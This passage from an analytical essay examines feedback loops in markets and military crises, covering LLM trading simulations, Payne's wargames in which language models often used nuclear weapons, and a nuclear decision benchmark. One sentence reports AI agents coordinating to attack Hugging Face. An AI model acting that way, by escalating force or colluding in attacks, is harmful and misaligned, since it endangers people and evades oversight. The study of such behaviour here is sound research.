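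The simulated share was thinly traded, so a sale of only about $12 million lowered its price by 2.6%. In a deeper market, a crash would need correspondingly more agents. The agents' behaviour was also based on just nine answers from each model in each situation. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers to allow for chance, the share of runs in which 300 DeepSeek agents turned the smaller sale into a crash ranged from 40% to 100%. They let Luna make live decisions in some runs, and the results matched, but those runs tested the fake headline and not the price loop.

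Another risk is that models tested on real past events may recognise them from their training data. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and share prices briefly plunged. When Wang and Saxena gave Gemini the report in its original wording, it sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. When they replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", it sold in 96% of cases. Gemini had apparently recognised the event from the original wording. A model that plays a leader in a famous crisis might likewise have learned in training how the crisis ended.

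A simulation's results also depend heavily on how its designers set up the traders. In *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026) used a language model only to suggest how cautious or aggressive four types of bitcoin trader should be, then ran an ordinary simulation 500 times. With those settings 17.6% of the runs crashed, compared with 0.8% when settings were drawn evenly from a broad range. Pham and colleagues limit their causal claims to the simulator, which seems right because a change in assumptions can multiply the number of crashes by 22.

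### The argument for a flash war

Some writers on military AI fear that opposing automated forces could escalate a conflict faster than commanders could intervene. They call this a "flash war", after the flash crash of 2010. In an example from Defense One, country A breaks into country B's computer networks to steal information. B's defences automatically trace the intrusion and attack A's computers, and A's defences respond in kind. Once the number of attacks passes a preset limit, one of the systems extends its retaliation to new networks. Officials on either side could order their own system to stop, but that would leave them exposed if the other side carried on.

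The argument depends on governments handing over the decision to retaliate to automated systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that they might, because faster weapons and sensors leave people too little time to make well-informed decisions, and a military that insists on human decisions falls behind. As evidence that governments are already willing to do this, the paper cites MonsterMind, which the US National Security Agency was developing, according to a 2014 leak. But the paper describes MonsterMind as a system to detect and block attacks. Blocking an attack would not sustain a loop as a counterattack would, because it gives the attacker nothing new to respond to.

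Keeping a person in charge might not help much. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* describes a commander who has minutes to respond to a warning that Russian tanks are crossing a border. The software that issued the warning also proposes the responses, and the commander has no time to check either. The commander may formally approve the decision while adding little judgement. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. If leaders are more likely to step back when they have longer to think, faster warfare removes some of that protection.

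In 2020 RAND researchers published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a report built around a war game in which human players commanded forces with many autonomous systems. They concluded that the speed of those systems had led to inadvertent escalation, in which someone acts deliberately but does not intend the act to escalate the conflict. Because people played all the roles, the game is much better evidence of how experts expected such machines to affect a crisis than of how the machines would behave.

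### Travel time and political control

If a loop's gain is below one, each response is smaller than the one before, and faster rounds only make the exchange die down sooner. Writers who warn of a flash war often infer a large war from fast machines without explaining why each response should be larger than the last. Defense One does give a reason, the preset limit that widens the retaliation, but only in an invented example.

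Physical weapons also take time to arrive. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs 40 minutes to cover 600 kilometres, however quickly a computer launched it. That may be long enough for a government to telephone its opponent or hold back its next attack. This argument is much weaker for attacks on computer networks, which can arrive almost at once, and for opposing drones already within range of each other.

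Political leaders have also kept control in real incidents. According to The Forge, an Australian defence publication, President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, then cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. The United States instead carried out cyberattacks on Iranian radar installations and missile batteries. A system programmed to retaliate for a lost aircraft would not have cancelled the strike.

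Drones may even reduce retaliation. In war games and surveys summarised by The Forge, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that participants retaliated less aggressively for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. In feedback terms, replacing pilots with drones lowered the gain. The Forge itself considers drones dangerous because of moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they will not bear the consequences. A commander who would never send a pilot across a border might send a drone. Both effects could be real, in which case drones would cause more incidents but each would provoke a milder response.

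The Forge's best example is an exchange in February 2018. An armed Iranian drone entered Israel from Syria, and Israel shot it down and bombed the base that had launched it. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli fighter, and Israel struck Syrian air defences before Russian intervention helped to end the fighting. The responses formed a loop that began with an uncrewed weapon, but the Israeli government chose to retaliate, and the episode moved slowly enough for Russia to step in.

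Nobody has documented a real flash war. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents the missile version of the 2010 crash as something "we can imagine", and Defense One calls its cyber conflict hypothetical. One real case it cites is the false alarm of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to pass the alert on. In that case, a person stopped the effects of a broken component, and no second automated system was responding to the first. The lack of a documented flash war is only mildly reassuring, because opposing forces that can both retaliate without human approval have had few chances to meet.

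### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They picked from 30 written options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither saw the other's choice before making its own. Occasionally the program replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and did not tell the opponent that it was unintended.

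In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military forces in the field. In 76%, a player threatened an attack with strategic nuclear weapons, which could destroy the opponent's country, or went further. The players never chose the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of their choices.

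There were three full nuclear wars. Gemini deliberately chose one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, a campaign of limited nuclear strikes in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other, and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. (Some of the paper's footnotes list all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice, but the main text is explicit that it was not.) Both games ended on that turn, so the accidents did not set off the kind of chain of mistaken retaliation that Schelling had feared.

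Three games that shared a scenario about protecting an ally come closest to a test of interaction, because the players differed:

| Players | Most extreme action | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | Use of nuclear weapons | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | Nuclear signalling, such as raising the alert level | 40 turns |

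Replacing Claude with a second GPT-5.2 prevented nuclear use, so the outcome depended on which models were playing, but that is not enough to establish a spiral. In Payne's figures, GPT-5.2 never went beyond a nuclear demonstration in this scenario. When it played Claude, only Claude used nuclear weapons, against an opponent that was holding back. Claude won every game that had no deadline, and Payne explains that its opponents' restraint made escalation look safe. Claude behaved more like the traders in 1987 who sold ahead of the portfolio insurers than like one of two frightened states.

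Other games look more like a spiral. After a player took a nuclear action, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time, though that figure would be more useful alongside the rate after milder actions. In one game between two copies of Claude, one called the situation an extremely dangerous spiral and then ordered a large nuclear attack, arguing that backing down would encourage rivals around the world. A model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice. If they were in this case, the player made a decision that depended on the other side and knew the danger, much as some leaders did in July 1914.

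Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Without a deadline, it lost all four games against other models, and the median of its most extreme actions was little more than nuclear signalling. With a fixed final turn, it won six of eight, and the median rose above the threat of a strategic attack. A player that is behind on the last turn will lose anyway, so within the game it has little to lose by escalating. Payne accepts that the deadline's effect cannot be fully separated from the effect of the scenario, because different scenarios had different deadlines.

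The scenarios also encouraged boldness. In one, the player read that its opportunity might not come again, and one leader's profile described him as unpredictable. Winning meant gaining territory, while the player suffered nothing equivalent to the millions of deaths in a nuclear war. Payne did not run the games with human players, but he cites a study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

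### Nuclear choices without an opponent

Asking models about a crisis in which nobody responds to them is one way to find out how much of this escalation came from interaction. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale, although it was designed to compare models, not to isolate the effect of interaction. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses.

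Each escalation prompt offered five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of answers were a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. The country being advised affected the answers more than the added pressure did. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

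Any escalation in these answers must have come from the model's choice, because the exercise ended before anybody could reply. The difference between under 2% here and 95% in Payne's games is not necessarily due to interaction, because the first figure is a share of single answers and the second is a share of whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 32 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, the highest rate for any model in the benchmark, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.981³², or about 46%.

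Repetition alone could therefore explain much of the gap. Interaction could explain the rest, but so could other factors, such as the deadlines, the reward for winning territory and the greater choice of nuclear options. Differences between models could also matter, because only GPT-5.2 took part in both studies.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. In a crisis with several automated advisers, one such chance answer could trigger responses from the others. Jensen and colleagues warn against judging a model by one run. This is a problem for the three games about protecting an ally, because Payne's comparison has only one game for each pair.

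The benchmark's results also only partly support the claim that capable models behave alike. Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 27 gave significantly different answers about escalation, but every model almost always answered no when asked whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons. Two models that choose force at different rates could still become more forceful in the same situations, and that kind of similarity is closer to what Ross and colleagues measured. But the results suggest that similarity depends on the subject, so a correlation between models' share trades is weak evidence of how those models would behave in a war.

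A more direct test would run one model through Payne's scenarios many times, first against another model and then against a scripted opponent that never escalates. If the model used nuclear weapons about as often against both, interaction would explain little of its behaviour. All of Payne's 21 games were between models, and the benchmark had no opponents.

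## How to tell an interaction failure from a deliberate choice

Nobody yet knows how much of the escalation in Payne's simulated nuclear crises came from the players' own inclinations and how much from their responses to each other. The crashes of 1987 and 2010 and the outbreak of war in 1914 pose the same problem, and the people involved in those events often had reasons to hide what they wanted.

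### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Strategists call escalation deliberate when a government knows that an act will widen or intensify a conflict and goes ahead anyway, as Germany did when it introduced poison gas in the First World War. Escalation is inadvertent when the government intends the act but does not intend to escalate, often because it does not realise how much the act matters to the other side. It is accidental when nobody in authority intended the act at all, as when a bomber crew hits the wrong city.

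Inadvertent escalation brought China into the Korean War in 1950. UN forces had driven the North Korean army out of the South and were pursuing it northwards. American officials considered whether this might provoke China and decided that it would not. Chinese leaders had tried to warn them, but too subtly, and did not realise that Washington had not understood. More recent work on Chinese records suggests that the line that mattered to China was the 38th parallel, although historians had long believed that the advance towards the Chinese border, much further north, provoked the intervention. A threat of punishment could not have prevented the mistake, because officials can't reconsider a decision to escalate if they don't know that they are escalating.

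Posen (1992) argues in *Inadvertent Escalation* that a conventional war in Europe in the 1980s could have pressured leaders to use nuclear weapons, even if nobody wanted a nuclear war and no machine failed. NATO would have had good conventional reasons to destroy Soviet air-defence radars and attack Soviet submarines in the Arctic. But Moscow also needed the radars for early warning of a nuclear attack, and some of the submarines carried the missiles with which it could retaliate. Soviet leaders who were losing both might have feared that they would soon be helpless, and fired their nuclear weapons while they still could.

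These categories describe single acts, whereas a feedback loop is a sequence that can include all three. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities for months. The first act was accidental and the replies were deliberate. The political scientist Richard Smoke's idea of uncontrolled escalation comes closer to describing a loop. As The Forge summarises it, this happens when one side crosses a limit without appreciating the full consequences, and the other side's likely reaction crosses further limits.

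Each side's beliefs about the other keep such a sequence going, and those beliefs may be wrong. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The United States called this an accident, but Iran's leaders treated it as a deliberate attack. A court judging the crew would need to know what they intended, but an analyst predicting what Iran would do next needed to know what its leaders believed.

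*Wars Are Not Accidents*, an essay on the fear that military incidents will escalate, argues that inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorisation. That may well be right, but authorisation is weak evidence that a government chose the outcome. Governments authorised every mobilisation in 1914, which leaves open whether any of them wanted the war that the mobilisations together produced.

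### Merton on unexpected results

In his 1936 essay *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the American sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why people fail to foresee the results of their actions. One is ignorance of something they need to know, as each bookseller was apparently ignorant of the other's pricing rule. Another is error, often the assumption that a method that worked before will work again, which the portfolio insurers made when they relied on finding buyers.

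People may also want an immediate result so much that they do not consider later ones. The fund company that sold so quickly in 2010 may be an example. Others follow a basic value without asking where it leads. Merton's example was the religious believer whose hard work and thrift make him rich, which in time undermines the austere life his faith requires. Finally, a public prediction can change behaviour so much that it fails to come true. In 1948 Merton named the opposite case the self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, a general staff that mobilises because it thinks war is inevitable can bring that war about.

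The reasons matter for blame. A bookseller who could not have known his rival's rule is less to blame than a fund manager who could have looked at the price and didn't. Merton also warned that people revise their stated purposes after the event, like a rider who is thrown from his horse and claims that he was simply dismounting. After a disastrous war, a leader who chose to fight may be tempted to do the opposite and claim that he was forced into it.

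### Four tests

These ideas suggest four questions to ask about any disaster that might be an interaction failure:

1. Did anyone aim at the outcome?
2. Did anyone foresee it?
3. Could anyone have stopped it in time?
4. Would it have happened with any one party's response removed?

In the clearest interaction failure, nobody intended or foresaw the outcome, and it would not have happened if one party had stopped responding. Intent and foresight are separate tests because people can foresee a result they do not want, as a lender who demands more margin in a crash may. Whether someone could have prevented the outcome also matters, because a person who foresees it and knowingly lets it happen has made a choice, even if somebody else started the sequence.

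Removing a response proves little without the other questions, because removing a deliberate choice can also prevent the outcome, as a burglary would not have happened without the burglar. The test also misleads when there are many similar parties. Suppose 100 identical sellers have a combined loop gain of 0.8, and so turn a 1% fall into a 5% fall. Without any one of them, prices would still fall by 4.8%, so each could truthfully say that the crash would have happened anyway. Without all of them, prices would fall by 1%. For a market, the test therefore has to remove a whole group, such as the portfolio insurers.

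| | Booksellers, 2011 | October 1987 | 6 May 2010 | 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone aim at it? | Almost certainly not | No sign of it, though some traders sold early to profit from a fall | No sign of it, though one trader was deceiving others | Disputed, mainly for Germany |
| Did anyone foresee it? | Apparently not | Yes, in outline | Nobody is known to have done so | Yes, as a serious risk |
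| Could anyone have stopped it in time? | Yes, either seller on any day | In part, through fund managers and exchanges | Perhaps the fund, in the first minutes; in the end an automatic pause did | Yes, several rulers over several days |
| Would it have happened with one response removed? | No | Probably a smaller US fall, by an unknown amount | Uncertain without the large sale | Uncertain, and less likely if Germany could have mobilised without attacking |

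The answers depend on how we define the outcome. Austria-Hungary certainly aimed at a war with Serbia in July 1914, but the outcome in the table is a war among the great powers. Likewise, a trader who wants the price to slip by a fraction of a point is not aiming at a crash.

Only the booksellers' case is almost purely an interaction failure. Either seller could have ended the price spiral at any time, but there is no evidence that they were watching. A seller who had noticed a price of a million dollars and left the pricing rule running would have been at least careless.

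The 1987 crash is harder to classify because a newspaper had reported the danger a week earlier. But people could know that portfolio insurance might deepen a crash without knowing that it would do so on Monday. The warning also gave no single pension fund a good reason to stop. A small fund that abandoned its program would have lost its own protection and, like one of the 100 sellers, changed the fall very little. The crash can therefore be partly an interaction failure even though people had foreseen the danger.

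The available evidence suggests that an ill-judged sale started the 2010 crash and that nobody intended what followed. Prices began to recover after the five-second pause, which suggests that the last part of the fall was an interaction failure. But the pause interrupted everyone's responses at once, so we can't use it to answer the fourth question for the fund's sale alone.

The evidence for 1914 points more strongly towards choice, because leaders foresaw the danger and had time to stop. But they may not have chosen the war itself, because the risks that several governments accepted separately may have combined into a greater risk than any of them intended. In his introduction to *New Light on 1914*, Jervis points out that disinterested scholars still cannot agree after a century with the documents, so he finds it unsurprising that the leaders of the time, who had less information, could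 not fully understand one another. This makes mistakes about the other side's intentions more plausible, though a government can misunderstand its enemy and still want to fight.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports a contrasting case, in which OpenAI's AI agents communicated with one another and jointly attacked the company Hugging Face. The agents were pursuing a shared aim, so the attack was not an unwanted by-product of separate responses.

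### Whether somebody had simply decided earlier

The hardest objection to this way of sorting disasters is that every automatic rule began as a choice. Someone at each bookseller entered a price multiplier. The fund company selected a program that would sell at 9% of trading volume regardless of price, and German officers spent years on the plan to march through Belgium. On this view, calling the response automatic hides the earlier decision, and the people who made that decision are still responsible for the result.

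But people who choose a rule don't necessarily choose what it does in combination with other people's rules. The prices climbed because of the product of the two booksellers' multipliers, and each bookseller chose only one of those. If profnath had set a low enough multiplier, both prices would have drifted down, even with bordeebook's decision unchanged, so that decision did not determine the result by itself.

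Someone else may also have made the earlier decision. When Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg supported mobilisation in 1914, he did not know that officers had included an immediate attack on Liège in the plan. The objection is right that someone had chosen to attack early, but that choice was not the chancellor's.

This defence weakens as people learn about the other rules. Trachtenberg stresses that Russian leaders understood what their own measures might lead to, not least because Germany had warned them. They were in the position of a bookseller who knew both multipliers. They could still doubt that Germany meant what it said, and the generals could argue that waiting was more dangerous, but neither argument makes the result a surprise.

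People can also lose the excuse of ignorance. After the Virginia data centres disconnected together in 2024, a public review explained why. When a much larger group disconnected in 2026, their owners and the grid operators could no longer say that nobody had imagined it. Two years may have been too short to replace the equipment or agree on new settings. Still, keeping a rule after its effects are known is a new decision, and it is harder to excuse than the original one.

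It seems better to say that a small investor who placed a stop-loss order before the flash crash accepted a risk, and then to ask how large that risk looked and how hard it would have been to avoid. If we said instead that anyone who uses an automatic rule accepts whatever it does in combination with others, every such investor would have willingly caused the crash, and we couldn't distinguish them from someone who wanted prices to collapse.

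### Automatic responses meant to frighten

People sometimes adopt an automatic response because it is dangerous in combination with other responses. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would ruin the side that made it. Saying that one "may" start a war is little more believable. As Schelling explains in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a government that says this admits it still has a choice, and its opponent will expect a sane government to choose peace.

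Schelling calls his solution to this "the threat that leaves something to chance". In a crisis, war might begin through a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misunderstanding. A government that creates a crisis exposes both sides to that danger, and its opponent can believe in the danger without believing that the government would ever decide on war.

He compares this to a driver who picks up a hitchhiker who then pulls a gun. The driver floors the accelerator and says he will slow down once the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver doesn't need to be willing to crash on purpose, because at high speed he could crash by accident. But he can only make the threat by starting to carry it out, so both of them are in danger until the hitchhiker complies.

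Schelling works out how large such a risk should be. Suppose that the disputed prize is worth 1 to whichever side gets it, and that a disaster costs the opponent X and the threatener Y. If the opponent defies the threat, disaster follows with probability π. The opponent does better to comply when

π > 1/(1 + X)

The threatener also runs a risk that disaster will strike before the opponent can comply. Let that risk be a × π, where a is a fraction. The threat is worth making only if

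π < 1/[a(1 + Y)]

With X and Y both equal to 9 and a equal to one half, the useful range lies between 10% and 20%:

| Chance of disaster after defiance (π) | Opponent's expected gain from defiance | Chance of disaster despite compliance | Threatener's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.5 | 2.5% | No benefit, because the opponent defies |
| 11% | −0.1 | 5.5% | +0.45 |
| 20% | −1 | 10% | 0 |
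| 100% | −9 | 50% | −4 |

The threatener should therefore choose the smallest risk that will frighten the opponent. Anything larger adds danger without adding persuasion.

A driver can deliberately risk a crash without wanting one. Schelling applies this to limited wars, where the losing side may prefer to keep a moderate chance of all-out war because that chance frightens the enemy. A government that took this advice would not want to remove every dangerous response from its forces. If all-out war followed, the government could not fairly call it a pure interaction failure, since it had created the danger on purpose.

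From outside, such a policy can look like ordinary caution. Schelling notes that putting forces on alert creates some risk of accidental war even if the government does so only for protection. A run of crises that end peacefully doesn't prove the policy is safe, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't prove the game is safe. The calculation also assumes that only one side creates the risk and the other can end it by giving way, as in the example of the hitchhiker, who cannot speed up the car himself. When two governments both raise the risk and wait for each other to give way, the danger may exceed what either calculated.

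In 1960, the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined a purely automatic threat, a device that could destroy all human life. A magazine reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). The device's owner would bury it deep underground and connect it to a computer with sensors across the United States. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device and nobody could intervene. Kahn wrote that, apart from the chance of a coding error, this seemed the "ideal" way to deter a direct attack.

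He described the machine in order to reject it, because if it failed, it would kill too many people too automatically. Schelling's formula shows why the number of deaths matters. If the response is certain (π = 1), the threat is worth making only if a, the chance of setting it off by mistake, is below 1/(1 + Y), where Y is how bad the disaster is relative to how good the prize is. If the disaster is a million times as bad as the prize is good, that chance must be below about one in a million.

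Kahn also imagined a version that would enforce a whole code of conduct on the Soviet Union by destroying the world after any violation. The Soviet Union would hurry to build its own machine and publish its own code. Each code would probably begin by forbidding the other side to have such a machine. Either machine could work as a deterrent alone, but as soon as both existed, the codes would require the destruction of the world.

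A paper from the Hudson Institute, which Kahn helped to found, lists six qualities he wanted in a deterrent. It should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident and controllable. The requirements that it be inexorable and controllable conflict, because an opponent who knows that somebody can stop the response may hope that somebody will.

An automatic threat also has to be public to deter anyone. Germany's warning to Russia on 29 July 1914 met that condition. The German plan to seize Liège was as rigid as a doomsday machine, but it could not deter anyone because it was secret.

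### Who answers for a joint result

After the 2010 crash, prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, whose false orders probably had a small effect, but not the fund company, whose real sale probably had a much larger one. Spoofing is the offence of placing an order while intending to cancel it, so a prosecutor can prove it without proving that the order moved the market. The fund company wanted to sell and did so, and American law set no general limit on how fast a company could sell its futures.

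There is a good case for this arrangement. Sarao would have wronged other traders even if prices had hardly moved, and a rule that punished sellers for how others responded would make any large sale legally risky. Still, one could fairly call the fund's 2010 sale careless, though not dishonest or criminal, because the fund had made a similar sale far more gradually before.

A court also cannot divide the damage by asking how much each party added. Suppose two groups of traders each respond with a loop gain of 0.4. Together they turn a 1% fall into a 5% fall, but if either group were absent, the fall would be 1.67%. Each group therefore made a difference of 3.33 percentage points. Those differences total 6.67 points, although the two groups together added only 4 points to the original fall. A court that charged each group for the difference it made would collect about 167% of the damage. If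 it charged each group only for the 0.67 points it would have added alone, it would collect about a third.

A more workable approach is to ask who could have seen the combination and had the power to change it. A user can usually see only one rule. In the 2010 flash crash, Barclays Capital supplied the fund's program but the fund chose the settings, so the fund is the more obvious place to look for carelessness. A designer with many clients may see more. Before the 1987 crash, each firm that sold portfolio insurance could add up the sales its models would recommend to all its clients, which a single pension fund could not do.

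Exchanges and regulators can often see more of the system than anyone else. Amazon could see both booksellers' prices, and a grid operator can ask every data centre for its settings. That gives them some responsibility for how the parts interact, but only for combinations they could reasonably have looked for. It should not excuse an owner who knows that a setting is dangerous and waits for someone else to forbid it. Responsibility is much easier to assign when one company owns all the rules, as Amazon did in its 2025 cloud outage.

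A bad outcome also makes everyone's earlier conduct look worse. Jervis observes that nobody agonises over responsibility for the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, partly because it ended in a quick victory, and he thinks the argument about 1914 would be different if the First World War had been short. The fund's sale in 2010 would have attracted little attention if more buyers had been present. It is fairer to judge a rule by what its owner could have known when adopting it, and to apply the same standard to owners who were lucky.

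Jervis teaches the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Occasionally a student asks who put the players in this situation. In a market, the exchange and its regulator create much of the situation. In 1914 no authority stood above the great powers, and the governments and general staffs that had to act in July had made many of the alliances and war plans that left them so little choice.

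## Whether pauses, limits and communication stop the spiral

Several remedies could have ended the booksellers' price spiral of 2011. A deeper discount from profnath would have brought the loop gain below one. Repricing weekly instead of daily would have left the gain unchanged, but the fifty-one rounds from an ordinary price to the peak would have taken about a year, and someone might have noticed. A seller who learned the other's multiplier would presumably have changed its own. Making the rules less alike would not have helped the booksellers, whose rules already differed, but might have kept some of Virginia's data centres on the grid in 2024.

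Remedies can change the loop gain, the speed of the rounds, the similarity of the responses or what each party knows about the others. A trading halt mainly slows the rounds, though it may also lower the gain by giving buyers time to arrive. But a halt is itself an automatic response, and it can trigger other people's rules.

### Price bands for US shares

The five-second pause that preceded the recovery in May 2010 covered only the E-mini futures contract. Many individual shares kept falling because the exchanges had no common rule for pausing them. Regulators approved such a rule within weeks, and in 2013 they began to replace it with a system called limit up-limit down.

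Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $40 over the past five minutes. The system sets a band 5% either side of that average, so nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. If buyers have not taken all the shares offered at $38 within 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes and reopens it with an auction. The bands are wider for smaller companies, and in 2015 they were also twice as wide just after the market opened. Under this rule, Accenture's shares could not have dropped from $40 to one cent in three minutes, as they did in 2010.

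Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015) at the fund company BlackRock called the morning of 24 August 2015 the first true opportunity to assess the new rules. Share prices had been falling around the world. The SEC's staff found that in the first fifteen minutes of trading, the shares of more than 20% of S&P 500 companies fell to at least 10% below their previous close.

InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts. 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold shares, like SPY, accounted for 1,058 of them, an average of more than three each. The other 80% of exchange-traded products did not halt at all.

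The halts made it harder for arbitrageurs to keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it held. On the New York Stock Exchange, safeguards meant to prevent a sell-off delayed the start of trading in nearly half of the shares that the funds held. Suppose a fund was worth $100 the day before. Half of its shares have opened 6% lower and are now worth $47. The other half have not opened, and an arbitrageur thinks they could be worth anything from $44 to $49, which puts the fund's value between $91 and $96. An arbitrageur who cannot sell the unopened shares may offer only $91 for the fund, and an investor whose stop-loss order sells at any price will have to accept it. That sale can push the fund's price to the edge of its own band and halt trading in the fund too.

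Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* (2015) reports that Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, confirmed that some funds had traded far below the value of their holdings. A speaker quoted in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* complained that five-minute pauses were too short for the underlying markets to stabilise, so some thinly traded shares and funds were quickly halted again. The law firm Katten notes that exchanges also lacked a uniform approach.

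Still, the number of halts does not show how much harm they did, since halts are always most common where prices move most. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index was also extremely volatile that morning, although every share listed on Nasdaq had opened on schedule, so the delayed openings in New York cannot be the whole explanation. Nadig (2015) reports in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump* that the SEC staff drew no policy conclusions. Novick and her colleagues at BlackRock stress that the market worked for most of the day. BlackRock sells exchange-traded funds, so it had a reason to limit the blame to the first hour, but the trouble did end fairly soon.

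### China's four-day circuit breaker

At the start of 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole stock market. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell by 5%, trading would stop for 15 minutes. If it fell by 7%, the market would close for the day. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule, the index fell by 5% in the early afternoon. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7% in about seven minutes. On Thursday the index fell by 5% within 15 minutes of opening, and the loss reached 7% less than three minutes after the pause ended. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

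Many people blamed the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt sell early because they fear being locked in, and their selling brings the halt closer. Hui Chen and his co-authors argue in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that this can happen without any panic. In their model, optimistic investors borrow from cautious ones to hold more shares. Nobody can sell during a halt, so a borrower's losses might exceed their entire wealth before trading resumed. Borrowers therefore reduce their debts before the halt by selling shares to the cautious investors, who will buy them only at a lower price.

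As a simplified example, suppose a share would cost $98 if a halt were impossible and $90 at the moment a halt began. Each percentage point added to the chance of a halt then lowers the price by 8 cents. If a $1 fall raises the chance of a halt by 5 percentage points, it causes a further fall of 40 cents, a loop gain of 0.4. Close to the threshold, the same $1 fall might raise the chance by 12 points, and the gain would be 0.96.

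Chen and his co-authors also find that the breaker makes prices more volatile, which makes a halt more likely. This effect is stronger when the cautious investors own little of the market, because the ordinary price then depends mostly on the optimists and has further to drop. But the model leaves out the main reasons for having a breaker. Its investors all see the same news at once and never trade by mistake, so a pause doesn't help them.

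The Chinese episode fits the theory, though other explanations fit too. Economic news was bad that week, the currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The index also fell by about 5% on the following Monday, when no breaker was in force. The design was poor, because the two thresholds were only two percentage points apart. Chinese investors also could not sell shares on the day they bought them, which gave bargain hunters another reason to wait.

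### The American halts of March 2020

The United States also has a market-wide circuit breaker. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. As the coronavirus spread in March 2020, the index reached the first threshold four times in eight trading days. A market-wide halt had happened only once before, in 1997.

| Date | First threshold | After trading resumed |
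|---|---|---|
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | Fell to 7%, and the market closed |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% | Fell to 7%, and the market closed |
| US, 9 March 2020 | 7% | Ended the day down 7.6% |
| US, 12 March 2020 | 7% | Ended the day down 9.5% |
| US, 16 March 2020 | 7% | Ended the day down 12.0% |
| US, 18 March 2020 | 7% | Ended the day down 5.2% |

The index never reached the second American threshold, even on 16 March, when it came within about a percentage point and a rush to sell might have been expected. A known threshold therefore does not always pull the market down to it. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody can know how the market would have behaved without it, especially as the Federal Reserve was also intervening heavily.

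The comparison suggests that the distance between thresholds matters. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would trigger a second in China, compared with six in the United States. The second halt would also have lasted only 15 minutes in the United States, but until the next day in China. With only two countries to compare, we can't tell which of these differences mattered most.

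### Hotlines and the navies' agreement

Nobody can halt every side in a military crisis at once, the way a stock exchange can halt trading, so governments have relied more on telling one another what they are doing. Washington and Moscow set up a direct teleprinter link, the original hotline, in 1963, after urgent messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis the year before.

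The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had informed Egypt. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have taken the flight for an American entry into the war, the kind of misunderstanding that brought China into the Korean War.

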